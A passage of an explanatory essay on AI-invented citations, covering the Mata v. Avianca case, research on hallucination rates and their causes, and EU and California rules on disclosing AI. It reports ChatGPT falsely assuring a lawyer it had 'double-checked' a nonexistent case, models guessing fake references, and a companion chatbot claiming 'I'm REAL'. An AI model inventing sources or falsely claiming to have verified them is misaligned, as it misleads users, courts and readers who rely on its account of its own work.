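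One of the six, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, a page reference to the *Federal Reporter* and the names of three real judges. The docket number belonged to a different case, the page reference led to another court's decision, and one of the judges sat on a different court. The text began with a claim over the death of George Varghese and then described an Anish Varghese who had been bumped from an overbooked flight. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". But Schwartz had seen only excerpts when he wrote his brief, and those he quoted resembled real legal writing.

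Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases. The judge ordered copies, and Schwartz assembled what ChatGPT had given him. Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, notes that five of the exhibits were screenshots with a button from ChatGPT's interface still visible.

When Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", it apologised for the confusion and replied that, "upon double-checking", it had found the case did exist and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The ABA Journal quotes a similar assurance about the other cases. ChatGPT had not double-checked anything and, as Willison notes, had no means of doing so.

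It is unclear whether this answer misled Schwartz. His first affidavit implied that it had reassured him before he filed the cases. Less than two weeks later, he said he had asked only in May, after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. Castel treated the changed story as a sign of bad faith. Schwartz had also searched for *Varghese* himself, failed to find it and kept quiet about that. Castel fined Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm $5,000 between them.

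### Why models invent references

The citation for *Varghese*, "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", gives a volume, series, page, court and year in the standard order. A model trained on many thousands of such citations can learn this pattern almost perfectly, but the pattern doesn't show which case begins on page 1339. In the terms used for mimicry, the format is the surface feature and the existence of the work is the indicated feature. The two normally occur together in human writing because the writer copies the reference from the work or a catalogue.

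AI researchers call plausible falsehoods of this sort "hallucinations". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain them by comparing spelling with birthdays. Spelling mostly follows patterns, so a model can work out how to spell a word it has rarely seen, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday because birthdays follow no such patterns. The researchers also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

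Their mathematical argument links writing to a simpler task. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, in which one has to say which is which. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for a model fresh from the first stage of training,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

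Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements and |*E*| the number of plausible errors. For references, |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, because there are far more wrong ways than right ways to combine names, titles and page numbers. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies in its training text, and it is usually small at this stage. So a model that can't tell true references from false ones will write false ones. A related result applies to facts that appear only once in the training text. For example, if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

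Famous papers appear in thousands of reference lists and obscure ones in very few, so the theory predicts more invented citations on obscure subjects. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarises an experiment that fits this prediction. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% of those on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

The theorem doesn't explain why a finished chatbot invents a reference when it could simply admit that it doesn't know one. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right then expects *p* points from a guess, so even a 5% chance makes guessing worthwhile. If a wrong answer cost *k* points, a guess would be worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*),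 which is positive only when

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the leading tests to stop penalising uncertainty, since a few extra tests for hallucination won't outweigh the many that reward guessing. Their explanation is convincing but incomplete. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and a company can reward its own model for admitting ignorance before the leading tests change.

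Training models to search may make them invent more citations. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares the mathematical answers of models from 2025 and 2026, all tested without internet access. The newer models cited far more works, and they invented more references per answer in every pair compared. The researchers conjecture, but haven't tested, that developers had rewarded the newer models for backing up claims with sources found through a search tool, and that the models kept citing when the tool was gone.

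### How often current models do it

In an early experiment by Walters and Wilder, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Newer models have not all improved on this. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in various fields and found that they invented from 14.23% to 94.93% of them.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) also reports very large differences between models, all tested without web search. For every developer with models of several sizes, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, partly because it answered only about half the requests. To many of the rest, it responded that it couldn't supply reliable details, which is what Kalai and colleagues would like models to do. Only one other model declined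 a substantial share of requests. Some models also cited real papers but described them wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched Claude Opus 4.6 in its share of verifiable references, but named the right authors less than half as often.

Web search helps a model find real works, but it doesn't prevent every invention. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that systems that can search still invent citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates include other false statements as well as invented cases, so we can't calculate how much searching helps by subtracting them from the rates for models without search.

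The earlier formula, *r*(1 − *q*), gives the confidence a reader should have that a well-formed reference supports its claim. For the best model in *GhostCite*, the share of references to works that don't exist, *q*, is 0.1423. Suppose that *r*, the proportion of real references that support their claims, is 0.9. The warranted confidence is then 0.9 × 0.8577, or about 0.77, compared with 0.90 for a reader who assumes that no references are invented. For the worst model, the warranted confidence is below 0.05. If each of the best model's references is equally likely to be invented, independently of the others, a list of ten has only about a 22% chance of containing no invented references.

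### Invented references in courts and journals

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material in legal documents. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put the total at 1,545 by 4 June 2026. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) reported the latest count in October, which was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States.

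The total has therefore tripled in less than a year. It grew by about five cases a day both before and after early June, so the pace in 2026 has been high but fairly steady. Some of the growth may come from lawyers and judges who now know to check. The database counts only cases in which somebody noticed the problem and a court wrote about it, so it can't be used to tell how many invented citations went unnoticed.

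Researchers can search scientific papers more systematically. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for the titles of 111 million references in scholarly databases. Some real works always fail to match, because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before ChatGPT. They treated the excess as invented. These are their estimates for August 2025:

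| Collection | Contents | Estimated share of references that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% |

Projecting this to the end of the year gives 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most papers that contained any had only a few, mixed in with real ones. This suggests that many authors accepted a model's suggestions without checking them all, and that relatively few let a model write the whole reference list.

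*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues identified 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers over about three years. This is far fewer than Zhao and colleagues' estimate of about 8,000 a month for PubMed Central alone. The collections may not match exactly, but the methods probably account for much of the gap. Topaz and colleagues counted individual references they had identified as fabricated, so they presumably missed some. Zhao and colleagues inferred a total from a statistical excess, which could include real works that their databases increasingly failed to cover. The actual number may lie somewhere between. Both studies found a steep rise, and in the *Lancet* study the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

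Smaller studies show the same trend. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 17 in a computing education conference's 2026 proceedings, up from 3 the year before, but describes them as still relatively rare.

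Journal readers are therefore in a very different position from chatbot users, even though the references look the same. At PubMed Central's *q* of 0.0027, invented works hardly reduce the confidence that a reference deserves. Readers are usually right to assume that a cited paper exists, so they have little reason to suspect an invented one.

Real researchers' names also make invented references more convincing. Zhao and colleagues matched some of the names on invented papers to real people, who had published 68.8% more than the researchers named in comparable real references. Like Grammarly's experts, the people named on invented papers receive credit for something they never wrote.

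### Real works that don't say what they are cited for

The text of *Varghese* cited several real decisions. One, *In re Rimstat*, was about punishing lawyers for misconduct and had nothing to do with the bankruptcy rule it was cited for. Another, a Supreme Court decision about the airline El Al, was named and cited correctly, but the sentence quoted from it was not in the decision. A clerk who checked only whether the cases existed would have missed both errors.

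A citation can mislead readers about whether a work exists, whether it is relevant or what it says. Readers who can't find a cited case may suspect that it was made up. If they do find it, they have to read it to discover that it is irrelevant, or search it for the exact words to discover that a quotation is invented. An invented quotation also falsely attributes words to a particular judge or author. Charlotin's database accordingly lists fabricated and misrepresented material separately. Zhao and colleagues looked only for missing titles, so they would have counted *In re Rimstat* as sound.

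*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) describes an older benchmark called ALCE, in which even the best systems gave complete supporting citations for only about half of their answers. In February 2025, the BBC published a study in which its journalists gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to the BBC's website and asked them questions about the news. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% had been altered or did not appear in the article cited. About a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. The assistants have since been updated, so the percentages may have changed, but the study shows that an answer can link to a genuine article and still misquote it.

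### Do people trust an answer more because it has references?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw either no citations, one or five. Some of those who saw citations were given random links from other people's questions.

Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and that five citations raised trust no more than one. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. People could see a link's address by hovering over it, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%).

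People who checked a citation trusted the answer less than those who didn't. Ding and colleagues suggest that doubtful people may have been more likely to check, but checking may also have lowered trust by exposing the bad links. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations. This would make sense if they had noticed that the links were irrelevant and disregarded them. To find out whether checking lowers trust, researchers would have to ask a randomly chosen half of the participants to check.

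In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated answers to 4,927 American adults. References increased people's trust in an answer and their willingness to share it by the same amount whether the references were valid, invented or broken. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree and those who had never worked in technology. References significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not in answers about vaccines or gun control.

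The two experiments disagree on whether people trust bad references less than good ones, perhaps because they used different kinds of bad references. Readers can sometimes tell at a glance that a link goes to an unrelated page, but they may not notice that a link is invented or broken until they click it. Invented scholarly references are more like the links in Li and Aral's experiment, because a model composes them to fit the subject. Neither experiment used scholarly references or court citations. Lawyers and scientists might be more careful than the public, although the results from courts and journals suggest that many are not.

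### When each reader assumes that somebody else has checked

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of them did not exist, although the authors named were real. One was *Tidewater Dreams*, a climate novel credited to Isabel Allende. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list for King Features, a company that sells ready-made articles to newspapers, and told 404 Media that he had failed to check it. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also published the list.

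The writer knew that a chatbot had suggested the titles, and could have checked all 15 in a few minutes. Readers saw only a printed list under the newspaper's name. Such a list is normally good evidence that the books exist, because a journalist would have held a copy or at least seen a publisher's catalogue. It was therefore reasonable for readers to believe the titles were real, but not for the writer. As with the spoof news report about barking dogs, the text reached a new audience without the information that might have made people doubt it.

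The same thing happened inside Mata's law firm. LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court. He read it for style and grammar but didn't look up any of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and took Schwartz's citation of *Varghese* as evidence that the case existed.

Scientific publishing has more checks, but people also rely on each other to do them. In a survey of 97 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to publication and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. An invented reference looks more trustworthy after each stage because readers assume that an editor or reviewer has looked at it.

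Software can break this chain for invented works by searching for each title, which takes seconds. Journals and courts could require this search before accepting a document. It wouldn't flag *In re Rimstat*, which is a real case, so somebody would still have to read it.

### Is an invented reference a deception?

On the usual definition of intentional deception, there is little reason to say that ChatGPT deceived Schwartz. Nothing suggests that it had a belief about *Varghese* to conceal. He asked for cases with a certain outcome, and it continued the conversation with text that looked like such cases. On Kalai and colleagues' account, this was a guess, like a student's bluff in an exam. Willison calls ChatGPT's later assurance about the databases "a flat out lie", but he also describes chatbots as role-playing programs that produce the most likely continuation. The second description would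 explain the assurance, since "Yes, I double-checked" is a very common reply to "are you sure?"

An invented reference could still be functional deception if somebody's false belief helped to explain why the model invented it. The first stage of training gives no such explanation, as with the claim about cracking knuckles. A test that rewards guessing doesn't either, because a guess earns points only if it is right, whether or not anybody believes it. If the first stage of training and such tests fully explain the invention, the reference is a mistake, however much harm it does.

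The opposing argument is that post-training may favour invented references because raters seldom look them up. Li and Aral's results make this more plausible, since people in their experiment trusted invented references as much as real ones. An operator may also benefit if customers return because the answers look well sourced. Nobody has shown that either effect explains a particular model's inventions. The conjecture in *ResearchMath-14K* suggests instead that developers were rewarding references to sources the model had retrieved.

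To help decide between these explanations, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on ratings from people required to open every reference and the other on ratings from people free to rate as they pleased. If the second copy invented many more references, the raters' false beliefs would explain the difference, but if both invented about as many, guessing would be the better explanation.

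Until then, "mistake" is the safer word for most invented references, though it doesn't excuse the people who pass them on. The clearest deception in *Mata v. Avianca* came from a person, LoDuca, who got extra time by telling the court that he was on vacation when he wasn't. Castel found that he knew this was false. A developer also can't treat each invention as an accident once it knows how often its model invents references. In 2023 ChatGPT displayed a notice that it might produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts, but such a general notice gave Schwartz no way to tell which of his cases were real.

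### References that readers know are invented

Novelists have invented sources for centuries, usually without misleading anyone. Susanna Clarke's *Jonathan Strange & Mr Norrell* has scholarly footnotes to books of magic that don't exist. The footnotes look like those in a history book, but readers who know they are reading a novel don't go looking for the books. They recognise the imitation, and much of the pleasure comes from how well it is done.

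Whether readers recognise an invented citation depends more on where it appears than on the citation itself. In 1936 Jorge Luis Borges published a review of an imaginary novel, *The Approach to Al-Mu'tasim*, in a collection of essays. Readers took the review for a real one, and by his own account a friend ordered the novel from London. Borges later included the piece in a book of stories, where readers had good reason to think the novel was invented.

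A chatbot can invent references harmlessly. A student who asks how to format a reference to a journal article may receive "Surname, A. (Year). Title of article. *Name of Journal*", and nobody will search for that article. If the chatbot instead gives a plausible title and author, the student will still understand that the reference is an example, but she may accidentally leave it in her essay, and her teacher won't know where it came from.

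Even people who are on their guard can overlook an invented citation. When Schwartz and his firm had to answer for the invented cases, they hired lawyers who knew exactly which cases were false. But the first version of those lawyers' brief listed three of them in its table of authorities, the list of sources a legal argument relies on. The lawyers soon noticed and corrected the mistake. An obvious placeholder, such as "Name of Case v. Name of Airline", would have been much harder to overlook.

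## The European Union's rule on what is obvious to the audience

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has required providers to design AI systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. A provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. It can leave out the notice if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI.

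Article 50(4) requires deployers, the companies and people who use AI systems professionally, to label deep fakes and some AI-written texts. Breaking any of these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is whichever is lower.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set out much of the detail in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, issued on 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they show the authorities who enforce the Act how the Commission reads it. *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, a summary of the May draft by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that such guidelines have considerable practical importance.

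### Whose understanding counts

The obviousness test comes from EU consumer law, which has long used the idea of an "average consumer". Under the European Commission's approach, the provider first works out who is likely to use the system, including people it didn't aim at but could reasonably expect to use it. The provider then considers how well informed and attentive an average member of that audience would be. It may assume more knowledge if only specialists can use the tool, but has to assume less if the users are likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities.

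A test based on the average user can overlook a minority. Suppose that 95 of every 100 customers of an online shop realise that its chatbot is software, and five think they are writing to a shop assistant. The average customer isn't misled, so on this test alone the shop wouldn't have to tell anyone. The Commission therefore adds that a provider can't rely on the exception when the general public can use the system and some vulnerable people would find it less obvious that it is an AI system. It also says the exception should apply only where there is "almost no doubt" about what people are dealing with. Neither restriction was in the draft that the European Commission (2026) published for consultation in May.

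A company could object that the Commission's reading rewrites the law, since Article 50(1) refers to a reasonably well-informed person and the guidelines, in effect, protect the least informed. The Commission can reply that, under the Act's preamble, providers should consider age and disability, and that exceptions to a protective rule should be narrow. It's uncertain which argument a court would accept. As policy, the Commission's reading has much in its favour, because a company can easily add one sentence of disclosure at the top of a chat.

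The Commission also warns that people may know chatbots exist but not recognise one when they talk to it. The blind tests support this, since even interrogators who had been told to expect a machine often failed to pick it out.

### A coding assistant

The European Commission considers the AI obvious in, for example, diagnostic tools that only trained health professionals use, office assistants for staff who have learned how the software works, and home appliances whose AI only helps to run the appliance. It doesn't consider the AI obvious in a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal, realistic avatars in virtual reality, or a helpdesk chatbot whose replies a customer might mistake for a person's.

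A coding assistant sold only to professional developers needs no notice either, because they have no reason to expect a human and can easily tell that software is making the suggestions. If the company then releases a free version to everybody, schoolchildren and hobbyists become part of the foreseeable audience, so the company should add a notice even though the software hasn't changed.

The company would have to do more if the assistant became an agent that could act on its own and contact other people. The agent might write to a volunteer who maintains free software and ask him to fix a bug. Unlike the developer who started the agent, the volunteer wouldn't know it was artificial. The Commission says an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The May draft required only the first disclosure. The addition is useful because the volunteer may care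 more about who wants the bug fixed than about whether software wrote the message.

### A role-play character

The European Commission's May draft assumed that any AI-controlled video-game character is obviously AI. The final version covers only characters in single-player games in which no other person could take part, and only if the character's nature is obvious to every user, including vulnerable ones. This correction is sensible because in a multiplayer game, the blacksmith who sells you a sword could be another player.

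Although a role-play website resembles a single-player game in that nobody else is in the chat, anyone can open it, and a character such as Emilie, the psychiatrist over whom Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI, talks about the user's real life. Under the guidelines, a provider offering such a character in the EU could hardly rely on the exception. It would then have to give users a notice, and the European Commission wants people told explicitly that they are dealing with something artificial and not human. Describing the character as fictional and not a real person may not be enough, since a human could also be typing a fictional doctor's lines. Calling the character an "assistant" or mentioning AI only in the terms of use is not enough either.

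One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for riskier uses, such as health advice and AI companions. Some American states already require them for companion chatbots.

Under the final guidelines, providers must also design a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature or seems likely to be confused about it. In May the Commission had only encouraged this. Big sis Billie's answer "I'm REAL" would clearly not meet the new standard. Anthropic's similar rule for Claude applies only to sincere questions, but the Commission makes no such distinction. Read literally, the guidelines would require a chatbot playing a sea captain to say it is an AI when a child playing the cabin boy asks whether the captain is a ghost or a man. A regulator would probably overlook a failure to do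 so, but the guidelines don't guarantee that.

### Deep fakes and the mixed audience

The audience test is stricter for deep fakes. The AI Act defines a deep fake as an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles existing people, things or scenes, and that somebody could mistake for authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented company director can therefore be a deep fake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't.

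A recording is authentic if it is what it purports to be, such as a minister's own voice, and truthful if what it conveys is correct. A cloned voice reading out a speech the minister gave is inauthentic but may be truthful. The survivor's story on Reddit was neither authentic nor truthful, but the definition of a deep fake doesn't cover it because it was text.

The deployer has to consider the different kinds of people who could reasonably be expected to see the content, not just an average viewer. If it would fool the children or elderly people among them, that may be enough to make it a deep fake. The deployer's intentions don't matter. Functional definitions of deception also leave out intention, but unlike this rule, they depend on whether anyone benefits from the mistake.

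There is good reason for a stricter test here than for chatbots. A chatbot's provider chooses where people will meet it and can build in an answer for confused users. A video can't answer questions, and it may reach many kinds of viewer at once. If ninety out of a hundred viewers recognise the fake, that doesn't help the other ten, particularly if they are watching alone.

The Commission narrowed the test between May and July. The draft referred to anybody who might see the content "at some point". The final text covers only the audience the deployer could reasonably foresee, so a company that puts a deep fake in its staff newsletter needn't assume it will reach the whole country. The final text also gives more weight to what viewers expect. Film viewers don't assume every building in the background was really there, so ordinary special effects don't usually make a film a deep fake. Making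 a living actor look younger, or recreating a dead one, still can.

### A satirical voice clone

When a deep fake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer still has to disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

A work can be both a deep fake and evident satire. For example, a radio comedy might use a clone of a prime minister's voice to announce that she is moving the capital to her holiday village. Listeners can recognise the sketch as a joke and still believe that the prime minister recorded it, since politicians occasionally record sketches for comedy programmes. The lighter duty is for cases like this one. A deep fake has to look or sound real to somebody, so if every foreseeable listener understood that the voice was an imitation, the sketch wouldn't be a deep fake and the station wouldn't have to label it.

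To decide whether satire is evident, the European Commission considers the style of the work, where people encounter it and what they expect there. All three suggest satire when a well-known comedy programme broadcasts an absurd announcement. The ordinary labelling rule applies if the audience might not recognise the satire, or if the work combines satire with information. If the programme used a cloned voice to report a new tax accurately and then make fun of it, the station would need to label the audio as clearly as any other deep fake.

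Under the lighter duty, the presenter could introduce the sketch by saying that the voice is an AI imitation. Listeners must have this information when they first hear the voice, and if many are likely to tune in halfway through, the station should repeat it where possible. In May the European Commission said that a mention in the closing credits didn't comply. It dropped that sentence in July but kept the requirement to disclose at first exposure, so a station that waited for the credits would risk breaching it.

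If a station posts the funniest 20 seconds of a programme that uses an AI voice imitation, it should label the clip as well as the programme, because it can foresee that the clip will reach people who don't know the programme. A listener who posts the clip for fun has no duty to label it, because the Act exempts purely personal use of AI, including deep fakes that people share on social media. People may therefore hear the clip without a warning, even though the imitation is most convincing in that form. Article 50(2) requires the company that provides the voice generator to mark its output in a way that software can detect, although generators already on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve these marks and to help people detect AI content, but doesn't make platforms responsible for labels under Article 50 merely because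 they carry such content.

### AI-written text on matters of public interest

Under a separate rule for text, a deployer must label AI-written text that it publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission's example is a newspaper website's AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision. The rule doesn't cover a chatbot's news summary for one user, because nobody has published it.

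The label isn't required if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject, and in July the Commission added that they must at least check the facts. A spelling check isn't enough, and neither is a quick approval by an editor who hasn't considered the substance. The exception no longer applies if anyone uses AI to make substantial changes after the editor has approved the text.

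This part of Article 50 comes closest to protecting readers from false content as well as from a mistake about who wrote it. The rule may not apply to a list of summer novels, but the *Chicago Sun-Times* supplement shows the purpose of the review. An editor who had looked up the titles would have found the invented ones. A "written with AI" label would have warned readers to be careful but would not have identified the invented books.

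Under this exception, however, a reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person wrote the text, whether software wrote it and an editor checked it, or whether the publisher broke the law. She has to trust that somebody checked it, as LoDuca trusted Schwartz in *Mata v. Avianca*. The Commission wants the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility to be easy to find. With those, she would at least know where to complain.

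Article 50 sets a lighter duty for satirical deep fakes but not for satirical text. The European Commission's draft excluded text meant for other purposes, such as entertainment, and listed novels and poems "in any genre" as examples. The final text no longer mentions entertainment, and its only remaining literary example is the fantasy novel. An AI-written column that mocks a finance minister expresses opinions about politics, so it might now need a label unless an editor reviews it. The final text doesn't explain how an editor should check the facts in a deliberately absurd column.

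These rules would treat the spoof report about barking dogs differently depending on who publishes it. A website that generates such reports for advertising money would have to label them, because no proper review would pass the claim about the council as fact. The sister acts privately, and a small closed neighbourhood group may not count as the public. So Article 50 might not protect the man with two beagles, even though he could pay for the same unnecessary dog training.

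### Knowing that it is an AI

Article 50(1) is designed to correct one false belief, that the other party in a conversation is human. The European Commission says this should help people judge how far to trust what the system tells them. It may help in a general way, but some of the most harmful mistakes in the earlier cases don't depend on believing that the system is human.

People who know they are dealing with an AI can still believe its false claims. The chatbot Emilie could begin every reply with "I am an AI" and still give a false licence number. A lawyer who knows he is using a chatbot can believe in the court decisions it invents, and the AI Act's rule on published text doesn't apply because the answer goes only to him. Grammarly's subscribers could learn that software wrote the advice and still think that Julia Angwin had approved it. Her name beside a written comment isn't a deep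 fake under the Act, because the definition covers only images, sound and video. A coding assistant doesn't need to give professional developers a notice, but a developer may still install a software package that the assistant made up.

Other EU law can apply to these mistakes. The Commission says explicitly that complying with Article 50 doesn't make a product lawful in other respects. EU consumer law prohibits businesses from misleading customers about a product's main features, even when the product is obviously an AI. A false claim to medical approval could well be covered. But enforcement depends on somebody noticing the claim and bringing it to an authority, whereas the AI notice appears without a complaint.

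The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can distinguish an AI from a human in conversation, which a notice identifying the AI would ruin. The exemption is reasonable for the blind tests, whose participants had agreed to take part. But it doesn't require consent, so researchers might try to use it for an experiment like the one on Reddit. The Commission leaves other ethical standards for research in place, and participants in such an experiment would have to rely on those for the protection that Article 50 doesn't provide.

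### *Kohls v. Bonta* and the label on a joke

An American court has considered a government requirement to label satire. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a parody of a campaign video for Kamala Harris, then the vice-president. An AI clone of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued the same day, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later joined the case.

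One of the laws, AB 2839, prohibited certain "materially deceptive" audio and video about elections. Its test, which resembled the EU's, was whether content would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The law allowed satire only with a disclaimer, in a set format, saying that the content had been digitally manipulated. Kohls's lawyers say the required text was too large to fit on his videos. Anyone who received unlawful content could sue for damages.

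Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* on 29 August 2025. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deep fakes. But the law applied only to certain subjects, and it penalised fakes that could harm a candidate but not flattering ones. American courts allow such a law only if it restricts speech as little as possible, and he found that this one didn't. He also found it too vague. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reports that California couldn't say whether Kohls's video broke the law.

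The judge also rejected the argument that the state was merely asking for a disclaimer. A compulsory label would "kill the joke", a phrase quoted in the headline of Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). This is the best argument against labelling parody, which often works by letting the audience take it seriously for a second or two before they realise what it is. A large notice at the start prevents this, so the author loses part of what he wanted to say, and the government adds its own words to the work.

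Kohls's own label weakens this argument a little, because it suggests he thought the joke could still work with one. But he chose its wording, size and position. The EU's lighter duty leaves most of those choices to the satirist and is easier to defend than California's fixed format. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because somebody still has to decide whether the satire is "evident". The Commission describes this as a case-by-case judgment, so a satirist who misjudges it could be fined for using too discreet a label. Cautious satirists may therefore label all their work prominently.

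Kohls himself might have to label a new video, though his 2024 one is too old to need a label. His lawyers say he relies on his viewers for a living, which would make him a professional under the guidelines, and the European Commission treats posting a deep fake on the open internet as distributing it in the EU.

Defenders of AB 2839 could argue that a false recording may do its damage just before an election, when there is no time to correct it. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Newsom's worry that AI could "undermine the public’s trust through disinformation". That argument supports restricting convincing fakes passed off as real, but the law also covered openly labelled parody unless the label met the state's specifications.

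The companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, failed for a different reason. Mendez held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025). California appealed in September 2025, and the arguments Kohls's lawyers describe from their March 2026 brief concern AB 2655. A second court has since reached a similar conclusion about a Hawaii law on election deepfakes. Bloomberg Law's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says* reports that the judge objected because the law prohibited speech that merely carried a "risk of harming" a candidate or official.

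The rulings leave open whether an American state could sometimes require a chatbot to identify itself. American courts generally give governments more freedom to require plain facts in commercial dealings than to add words to political speech. Telling a customer who asks about a refund that the helpdesk is software doesn't spoil a joke or anything else its owner was trying to express.

### California's bot law

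California also has an older law, Senate Bill 1001, passed in 2018. It makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate with someone in California online with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The user must also aim to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law.

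This is a legal version of intentional deception, and it requires intent to deceive about both who is speaking and what they say, which were separate in the Reddit experiment. Its main advantage is that it doesn't restrict harmless imitation. Someone who runs an account in the voice of a medieval monk for fun doesn't have to work out what an average follower would find obvious, and a parodist isn't liable unless he is also trying to cheat people over a sale or a vote. It therefore avoids most of the problems with AB 2839.

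A rule that applies only when someone intends to deceive people to sell something or win votes misses many cases. The Zurich researchers meant to hide that AI had written their comments, but they weren't selling anything or seeking votes. A company whose companion chatbot tells a confused man that it is real may never have intended him to believe it, and proving otherwise could require years of internal messages. A European regulator could compare the chatbot's answer with the provider's duty without having to establish anyone's intent.

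The European approach therefore makes most sense where a provider controls a conversation and can easily inform people, who need the information just as much whether or not anyone means to fool them. The case for looking at intent is strongest for finished works, because a compulsory label changes what the author is saying and a court can examine what the author intended. California's defence for disclosed bots has the same weakness as Article 50(1). A bot that discloses that it is software but falsely claims that a doctor approved the pills it is selling would satisfy the bot law, and the buyer would have to rely on other laws.
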